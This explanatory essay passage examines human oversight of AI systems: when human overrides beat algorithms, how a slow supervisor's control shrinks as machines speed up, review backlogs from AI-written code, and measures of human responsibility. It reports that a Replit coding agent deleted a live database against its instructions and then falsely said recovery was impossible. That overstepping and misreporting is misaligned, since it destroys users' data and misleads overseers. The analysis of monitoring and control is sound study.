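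By the same rough count as above, the arrangement gets about 770 cases right, the same as the AI alone. It is a good way to keep people involved without losing accuracy, but on average it doesn't seem to create synergy. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. In some experiments on fake hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance, it did worse than giving advice with explanations.

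Discussion between people may also help. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues had 46 students solve 19 logic puzzles with an AI, either alone or in groups of four. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that the first nine were correct, to build trust, and six of the last ten were wrong. The AI improved results, especially for weaker students. Groups relied on it less than individuals did, and talking to each other helped them more than the AI did. With only six groups and an imitation AI, the study can't show how large these effects would be elsewhere.

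### Why some overrides help

Private information is the best-supported explanation for overrides that beat the algorithm. The better bail judges used details that the algorithm ignored. According to Angelova and colleagues, Agarwal and co-authors (2023) similarly found that radiologists who received an algorithm's predictions did not make correct decisions more often on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient. But more information doesn't always help, since the worse judges had the same reports as the better ones.

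People can recognise a machine's errors without having information it lacks. A doctor looking at the same image as an AI may notice that the program misjudged a mole because of a ruler beside it. The bird experiment fits this explanation, because people and the AI saw the same pictures and still did better together. People who do the task badly also seem to be poor at recognising the machine's errors, which would explain why better machines don't automatically produce better teams.

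Trust better explains how often people override recommendations than whether they override the right ones. The Wisconsin judge accepted more recommendations after seeing them but was no more accurate. Elected judges became stricter before a vote and then returned to normal.

The evidence on time pressure is much weaker. Bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city lasted under five minutes, and the judges had usually decided beforehand from a written report, but nobody tested whether giving these judges more time improved their overrides. Time pressure might even raise accuracy if it leads people to accept the machine's answer. In this section's first example, the team's total would rise from 880 to 900 if the person were too busy to override anything, although the 30 errors that the person used to repair would go uncorrected.

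Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes tests that would measure this directly. They would score people alone, AI alone and teams, with fixed amounts of human time and computing, and show how much an extra minute of human time adds. For the person in the example, an extra minute spent on overrides could make the results worse. The lab is still preparing its own tests.

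### What carries over to chess

The accounting applies to chess, with expected score in place of right and wrong answers. As engines improve, a player must be more selective for overrides to help. But many overrides make no difference, because several moves may be equally good or may all leave the position drawn. A player who often replaces the engine's choice with a slightly worse move in a safe position could therefore do far less harm than a judge with the same error rate.

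Overrides are also much easier to evaluate in chess, because an experimenter can play out a position many times from both the engine's move and the person's. The same team would have to continue from each move, because a good override helps little if the engine then follows a different plan. With enough repetitions, this could show whether a particular player's overrides help, which the freestyle tournaments could not.

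Private information should matter less in centaur chess than in bail decisions, because both partners can see the whole board and the player has nothing like the details in a bail report. The player may still know things the engine doesn't, such as how an opponent tends to play. Cramton and Stephen used this kind of knowledge in 2005 when they guessed that Dobrov would answer one of their opening moves quickly.

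The success of 10% of the judges is therefore a poor reason to expect that 10% of chess players could improve a modern engine's play. It may still be relevant that these judges were no more experienced than the other judges. Similarly, Krakowski and colleagues found that players who worked well with engines weren't necessarily better at ordinary chess. An employer or team captain who selected people by experience or rating could easily pick the wrong ones.

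Chess players could also react mistakenly to a single bad outcome. One player in the study by Nargund and colleagues tried to limit the AI partner's choices after it lost a knight. This was more reasonable than the judges' reaction to an unrelated defendant, because the lost knight was evidence about the partner. But a top engine's sacrifice can look like a blunder for several moves, and a player who started overriding the engine then would often spoil it.

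A human chess player could most plausibly improve on an engine's decision by recognising a kind of position that engines misjudge, such as the one Penrose devised. Such positions are rare in ordinary play, so a person who looks for them on every move will have many chances to mistake an ordinary position for one.

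## How much control a slow supervisor has over a fast system

An override can help only if the supervisor sees the decision in time. When a machine starts deciding faster, a supervisor with the same formal powers reaches a smaller share of its decisions, or reaches them later, and so has less influence over individual decisions. Speed weakens the supervisor's control over aims less, because a person can set a goal or a limit once and have it apply to thousands of decisions, provided somebody checks that the system keeps to it.

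### Approval, stopping and later review

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, watch the system and stop it when something goes wrong, or check its decisions afterwards. Suppose a person needs two minutes to examine one decision, and also two minutes to notice a fault and stop the system. The effect of a tenfold increase in the machine's speed depends on the form of supervision:

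| Form of supervision | 600 decisions an hour | 6,000 decisions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first: decisions added to the queue each hour | 570 | 5,970 |
| Power to stop: decisions made before the stop takes effect | 20 | 200 |
| Review afterwards: share of decisions examined | 5% | 0.5% |

Requiring approval gives a person the final say over every decision, as long as the machine waits for it. If the machine makes 600 decisions an hour and the reviewer can check 30, an eight-hour shift leaves 4,560 decisions in the queue, or 152 hours of work. The organisation can slow the machine to 30 decisions an hour, employ 20 reviewers, let most decisions through without review, or ask the reviewer to work faster. At six seconds per decision, one person could approve all 600 each hour and would still have the final say, but would probably have very little influence.

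In air traffic control, the amount of traffic that controllers can monitor is what mainly limits how many aircraft an airspace can hold, as Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. Some automated tools therefore work on plans up to seven days ahead, which gives people ample time to review the recommendations. A person who approves a plan settles many later decisions at once, but only as long as the day goes roughly as planned.

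A supervisor who can stop the system doesn't slow it down, but can't change what it did before the stop. If a fault makes every decision wrong and the system makes 20 decisions before the supervisor stops it, a system ten times faster would make 200 wrong decisions in the same time. People can't react ten times faster to compensate, but an automatic limit can, such as a rule that blocks any payment above a certain amount. A person can set that limit in advance.

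Reviewing a decision afterwards works best when somebody can still undo it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Replit coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A supervisor who relied on that report would have given up on a repair that could have worked.

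A supervisor who can't catch most of a fast system's individual errors can still discover a common fault by later reviewing a random sample of its decisions. How much the sample reveals depends mostly on its size, and hardly at all on how many decisions the system makes. If 1% of decisions are harmful, 240 random checks in an eight-hour day have a 91% chance of including at least one harmful decision, whether the system makes 600 decisions an hour or 6,000. But the faster system will have done ten times as much damage by then, and the sample will usually miss rare faults. If one decision in 10,000 is harmful, the same 240 checks have only a 2% chance of including a harmful one.

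### What thirty reviews an hour can catch

Take the system that makes 600 decisions an hour, and suppose six of them are harmful. The person reviews 30, or 5%, before they take effect and recognises any harmful decision among them. If the 30 are a random sample, the person catches

$$30 \times \frac{6}{600} = 0.3$$

harmful decisions an hour on average, or one every three hours and twenty minutes.

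If a program ranks the decisions by risk and puts three of the six harmful ones among the 30 the reviewer checks, the reviewer can catch up to three an hour. That number would be 0.3 with a random sample and zero without the reviewer. Most of the benefit requires both the program and the reviewer, so it can't be divided into a machine share and a human share.

But the selector now decides which decisions the person sees. Three harmful decisions an hour take effect unreviewed, while a reviewer who keeps finding bad decisions may well conclude that the review is working. If the selector's designers overlooked some kind of harm, the person has no say over it. This narrows the person's options, as a chess partner does by shutting in the queen, even if nobody intends it.

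The supervisor can guard against it by reserving some reviews for random checks. Suppose 20 reviews are enough to cover the three harmful decisions the selector finds each hour, and the other ten are a random sample of the remaining 580 decisions. Those ten catch about 0.05 harmful decisions an hour, or two in a 40-hour week. This prevents very little harm, but it gives a rough estimate of how many harmful decisions the selector misses, which the selected cases can't provide.

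Reviewing faster can also help. A person who spends 30 seconds on each decision reviews 120 an hour. If they recognise only half of the harmful ones they see, random review catches 0.6 an hour, twice as many as careful review. Whether faster review is worthwhile depends on how quickly accuracy falls and how many sound decisions the person wrongly rejects.

### A company that doubled its output

Software companies have run into this problem on a large scale. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the code. AI tools let programmers produce pull requests much faster, but people still need time to read them.

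He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

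| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company also had more developers, so its total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier number. The number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. By these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, even though the share they reviewed fell. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout.

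An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a careful reviewer may find nothing to criticise. But if reviewers had been as careful after their load doubled, they would probably have commented on more pull requests, unless the code had improved.

The available measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. The researchers interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. Their measures miss service failures, unnoticed faults, and code that will be hard to maintain. Reversals also make up a smaller share of pull requests when the total grows quickly.

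These results don't show how much the human reviewers had been contributing. The automated reviewers may have replaced them well, the human reviews may have caught few serious faults, or the harm may not have appeared yet. To find out, the company could let a random selection of similar pull requests skip human review and count the faults in both groups over the following year. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically, but it didn't choose them at random.

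The company also gave its staff unlimited AI tools and encouraged their use, so the increase in output is probably near the upper end of what other firms could expect. The tools caused only part of that increase. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same months, is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, although they did not need more rounds of revision. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review.

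Machines could instead review each other's code without a person involved. Selvanayagam (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 AI-authored pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub that had at least one AI review. Only about 1.6% of the AI-authored pull requests identified in the study had a review by an AI product from a different company or developer. A reviewer built on the same model as the author could share its blind spots, as two similar chess engines do, so a high rate of automated approval may be weak evidence that the code is good.

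The company's managers chose the aim and achieved it, but their chosen measure, the number of merged pull requests, didn't reflect the decline in human review. A manager who looked only at that number would have seen a complete success.

### When a person should take back control

Instead of spreading a reviewer's attention evenly, an organisation can let the system work alone most of the time and have a person take over when trouble seems likely. Yan and colleagues built a mathematical model of this choice. Work on a project proceeds in one of two modes:

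- In the **human-directed mode**, a person chooses what to do, with AI assistance, and decides how much effort to spend on checking the AI's work.
- In the **autonomous mode**, an AI system that doesn't change during the project chooses what to do, with only a small automatic safeguard.

The model assumes that mistakes come in clusters. A coding agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result can lead it to misread the next test. The expected number of incidents per hour is therefore a constant baseline plus a contribution from each earlier incident, which fades with time. In a simplified form,

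$$\lambda(t) = \mu + (1-e)\sum_{t_k < t} \phi(t - t_k)$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline, $t_k$ are the times of earlier incidents, $\phi$ describes how their effect fades, and $e$ is the checking effort, from 0 to 1. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 incidents an hour and a recent incident adds 1. Without checking, the rate is 1.5 an hour. With an effort of 0.6 it falls to 0.9, because checking weakens the chain of errors but leaves the baseline alone. The cost of checking grows with the square of the effort, so doubling the effort quadruples its cost.

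The supervisor chooses a switching rate $\nu$, not the exact moment of a handover. The average wait is $1/\nu$, and the chance that the switch happens within a time $h$ is $1 - \exp(-\nu h)$. At a rate of six an hour, the average wait is ten minutes, and the person has a 39% chance of taking over within five. A system making 600 decisions an hour would make 100 of them during an average wait. Yan and colleagues say their model doesn't describe an emergency stop, which would need a separate mechanism.

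A high switching rate costs more to maintain, and each handover carries a fee. The best policy weighs these costs, together with the costs of human work and checking, against the quality of the project and a penalty for instability. Yan and colleagues trained a program to find such a policy in a simulation. Higher scores, meaning less negative ones, are better:

| Policy | Starts in autonomous mode | Starts in human-directed mode |
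|---|---|---|
| Learned switching | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching without a record of incident timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Always autonomous | −98.1 | |
| Always human-directed | | −96.0 |

Switching between modes beat staying in autonomous mode, but it beat keeping a person in charge throughout only with the record of when incidents had happened. In runs that began in autonomous mode, the share of time under human control rose from 0.9% when incidents triggered others at half the standard strength to 46.4% at the standard strength and 73.6% at one and a half times the standard strength.

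The price of human work mattered just as much. When the fixed cost of human operation rose from 25% below its standard level to 25% above, the share of time that a human operated the system fell from 76.0% to 13.7%. In an organisation that followed such a policy, a change in wages could take most of the control away from staff without anyone deciding that it should. Whoever sets the costs and penalties in the model would have more influence than the person who sometimes takes over.

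There is some evidence that incidents cluster. In records of coding agents and agents doing other multi-step tasks, models that used the history of incidents predicted later incidents better than models that didn't. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and the coding test contained only 52 incidents.

The evidence that taking over helps comes entirely from the simulation, which assumes that the human-directed mode is more reliable and that checking weakens the chain of errors. Studies of human overrides give reasons to doubt this wherever the machine is better at the task. The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly. With slower detection, incidents could pile up before the person reacted, and Yan and colleagues suggest that steady supervision might then be more useful than waiting for warning signs.

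### Measuring a supervisor's influence

Since influence is the change in outcome when somebody replaces a partner, the most direct way to measure it is to make the replacement.

In the capacity example, replacing a reviewer who sees a random sample with one who approves everything lets 0.3 more harmful decisions through each hour. A reviewer who also wrongly rejected many sound decisions could make the overall result worse than approving everything would. The method shows whether the person helps, but it needs comparable cases, and an organisation may not want to remove its supervisors to test this.

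Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, developed a measure that does not require a replacement. Their 2018 paper, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, separates a person's assigned duties from their causal responsibility, meaning their actual contribution to what happens. This resembles the distinction between having the final say and having influence.

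For a machine that gives one of two signals and a person who chooses one of two actions, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, use the formula

$$\text{Resp}(X) = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here $X$ is the person's action and $Y$ the machine's signal. $H(X)$ is the entropy of the action, a measure of how uncertain it is before anyone knows the signal:

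$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

$H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the signal is known. The result is 0 if the signal fully determines what the person does and 1 if the person acts independently of it.

Suppose a program recommends blocking half of a set of payments and releasing the other half. A clerk who always follows it scores 0. If the clerk instead departs from one recommendation in ten, equally often in each direction, $H(X)$ is 1 bit and $H(X \mid Y)$ is

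$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47$$

so the clerk scores 0.47. If the clerk sees only 5% of the payments and the rest go through as the program recommends, the final decisions depart from its recommendations in just 0.5% of cases. The same formula applied to all the payments gives about 0.05.

Douer and Meyer's formula doesn't measure whether the person was right to depart from the machine's recommendations. A clerk who overrides one recommendation in ten by rolling a ten-sided die gets the same 0.47 as one who picks out the program's errors. The formula measures how far the person's actions vary independently of the machine. The replacement method measures what difference the person makes to the result, so it would distinguish the two clerks.

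#### An alarm in a dairy

Douer and colleagues applied the formula to the control room of an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk container is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor on one of the 30 containers fails and indicates that a full container is empty. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

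An alert is correct 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell on their own whether a container was empty 90% of the time, since they might remember filling it. Even when an operator believes that the container is full, the chance that it really is full is only about 0.2%. The factory's average costs then settle the choice:

| Operator's response when suspicious of an alert | Cost if wrong (shekels) | Chance of being wrong | Expected cost (shekels) |
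|---|---|---|---|
| Flush the container | 5,040 | 0.2% | 11 |
| Go and look inside | 750 | 99.8% | 748 |

The operator should therefore always obey the alert, and the formula gives the operator a responsibility of zero. The operator makes the final decision, because nothing is flushed until they press the button, but an operator who acts correctly adds nothing to the alert.

The researchers then described a case to five of the factory's staff in which an operator obeyed a false alert during a busy shift and ruined about 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the worker bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor held the worker fully responsible, and the finance manager, the quality manager and a production worker gave answers similar to the supervisor's. Five people are too few to show how common these views are. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical,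 Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, also studied the question in the laboratory, where they calculated responsibility from what people did. In those experiments, people tended to assign more responsibility to others than to themselves in the same situation.

The supervisor reasonably objected that the operator could have called the colleague who had filled the container half an hour earlier, which would have taken far less time than climbing up to look inside. The calculation allows only two responses, flushing or inspecting, so its answer of zero depends on leaving out the option of calling.

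In their original analysis, Douer and Meyer used autonomous weapons as the main example and found that human responsibility is often low even when people have major functions. They concluded that a policy of keeping a person "in the loop" can be misleading and may simply provide somebody to blame when the system fails. Their model ignores time and assumes constant conditions, so it can't show how a person's responsibility changes as a machine speeds up unless someone recalculates the probabilities for the new speed.

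### Control as a loop that can break

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not certain to be achieved, and to achieve them reliably. Achieving a goal requires a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. Each of these three functions can fail while the others work, so a single number doesn't show why a supervisor has little influence.

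In the dairy, sensing failed. The operator's decision was sensible given the alert, and the button worked. In the capacity example, the selector limits what the reviewer can sense. A reviewer who gets six seconds for a decision that needs two minutes will probably fail at deciding, and one whose stop order arrives 200 decisions late has failed at intervening. These failures have different remedies, since a faster stop button doesn't help someone who never saw the fault.

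A control loop can also work properly but be too weak. Chin and colleagues borrow the term "requisite variety" from cybernetics for the capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the plan. This includes how often the supervisor can intervene. A reviewer limited to 30 interventions an hour can handle six harmful decisions in that hour if they are easy to find, but not 60. The goals of different parts of the system must also be compatible, and somebody must be able to change them when they lead to bad results.

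On this account, control is always held by a particular person or group, at a particular level. In the company that He and colleagues studied, management reached its production goal while people examined less of the code. Management could control output while an individual reviewer was losing control over what went into the product. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If a backlog makes review useless, there may be nobody directing the result.

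This definition readily counts people who rely on machines as being in control. A factory owner who reliably gets cheese is in control of that goal even if no employee ever makes an independent decision. Assessing the employee's part in the work requires a narrower measure, such as Douer and Meyer's.

### Who steers a cyborg?

Chin and colleagues' emphasis on goals helps with an older dispute about people who think and write with a language model. In *Cyborgism*, Kees and Janus (2023) proposed such partnerships to speed up research on AI safety. They wanted to use "base models" (language models trained only to predict how a text continues) rather than hand the research to autonomous agents, which they considered dangerous.

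Their main example is Loom, a program Janus built for writing with such a model. The model produces several continuations of a text, the person picks one, and the model continues from there. The continuations form a tree, and the person can return to any branch. Janus describes generating from fewer than five to about a hundred continuations, and usually choosing again within a paragraph.

*Cyborgism* argues that the person in this arrangement is in control because "the human is the only one steering". An agent's preferences repeatedly push its thinking in the same direction, and these small pushes add up. According to Kees and Janus, a base model has no such preferences. Its text follows patterns but has no consistent direction, so the person's repeated choices give the work its direction.

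Several readers disagreed. One accepted that "the human is doing the steering" captures something important but called it false without qualification, because the model also steers each time it produces a continuation. Another thought the most basic objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether the person still controls the partnership, or whether the machine does, or something in between. Someone suggested in reply that the combination could develop goals that neither partner had before.

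Simple arithmetic supports the critics on influence. Choosing one of 16 continuations conveys at most 4 bits of information, as much as four yes-or-no answers. Writing a paragraph takes far more than four such choices, and the model makes nearly all of them. Janus found that a person could steer the text anywhere without writing a word, but could constrain only so much at once. Althöfer had the same problem with his two chess computers, which never offered him the winning rook move.

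Small choices can still determine the course of a long text. Over 50 paragraphs, the person makes 50 such choices, up to 200 bits in all, and they can all push the text in the same direction. If the model's own tendencies have no consistent direction, they may partly cancel out while the person's choices accumulate. The person could then determine the text's aim and general direction even though the model wrote almost every word.

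That defence weakens if the person's aims change along the way. One reader reported that the barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text had disappeared during long sessions. A person in that state might still choose every branch and sincerely endorse a conclusion they would have rejected at the start. Kees and Janus themselves saw a significant risk of building systems in which the person isn't the source of the goals, and warned that it would be tempting to record people's choices and automate them.

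Researchers could settle part of the dispute by giving people a question and a stated aim, then randomly assigning each person one of several models to work with. If the conclusions depended mostly on the person, that would support Kees and Janus; if they depended mostly on the model, that would support their critics. Asking participants about their aims again a month later would help detect drift they hadn't noticed.

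The argument also depends on the kind of model. Kees and Janus say that training a model to follow instructions or pursue goals makes it more like an agent, with preferences that are hard to see. By their reasoning, when a person works with such a model, the model also influences the direction of the work.

Another reader objected that the person's speed limits how fast the pair can work. If the model needs four minutes for a piece of work and the person needs one minute to choose, an infinitely fast model would make the pair only five times faster, because the person would still need that minute. An agent that never waits for a person has no such limit. One reply was that people should build tools that keep them in the loop for as long as possible, while accepting that fully autonomous systems would eventually be faster.

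### Where chess is a poor model

The rules of chess prevent an engine from taking two turns in a row, inventing a new kind of move or taking away its partner's right to play. A coding agent with broad access can delete a database, and if there is no backup, nobody can work with the data again. Chess rules also define what counts as a decision, so it is easy to calculate each partner's share of a team's moves. An agent that writes a file might have made one decision or a thousand, depending on whether one counts files, lines or words. A person who approves the agent's plan makes one decision, which may matter more than all of the agent's.

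Partners in a chess team normally agree on the aim, and the score shows whether they achieve it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe decisions in power, rail and air-traffic networks that involve several parties and must balance conflicting objectives. In these networks, a change that helps one person may harm another, and a supervisor may override the machine because their objectives differ. The software company also had a score, the number of merged pull requests, but this measured how much code the staff produced, not how useful it was.

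For a slow partner, the most important difference between chess and air traffic control is that a chess position stays the same while the player thinks. Ten minutes of thought uses ten minutes of the player's clock, but neither the engine nor the opponent can move in the meantime. In the same ten minutes, an airliner flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers more than 130 kilometres, so by the time a controller had worked out a good answer, the original problem would no longer exist. The freestyle and correspondence players who improved on their engines did so under rules that kept the position fixed while they thought. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a person could improve on a system that keeps acting.
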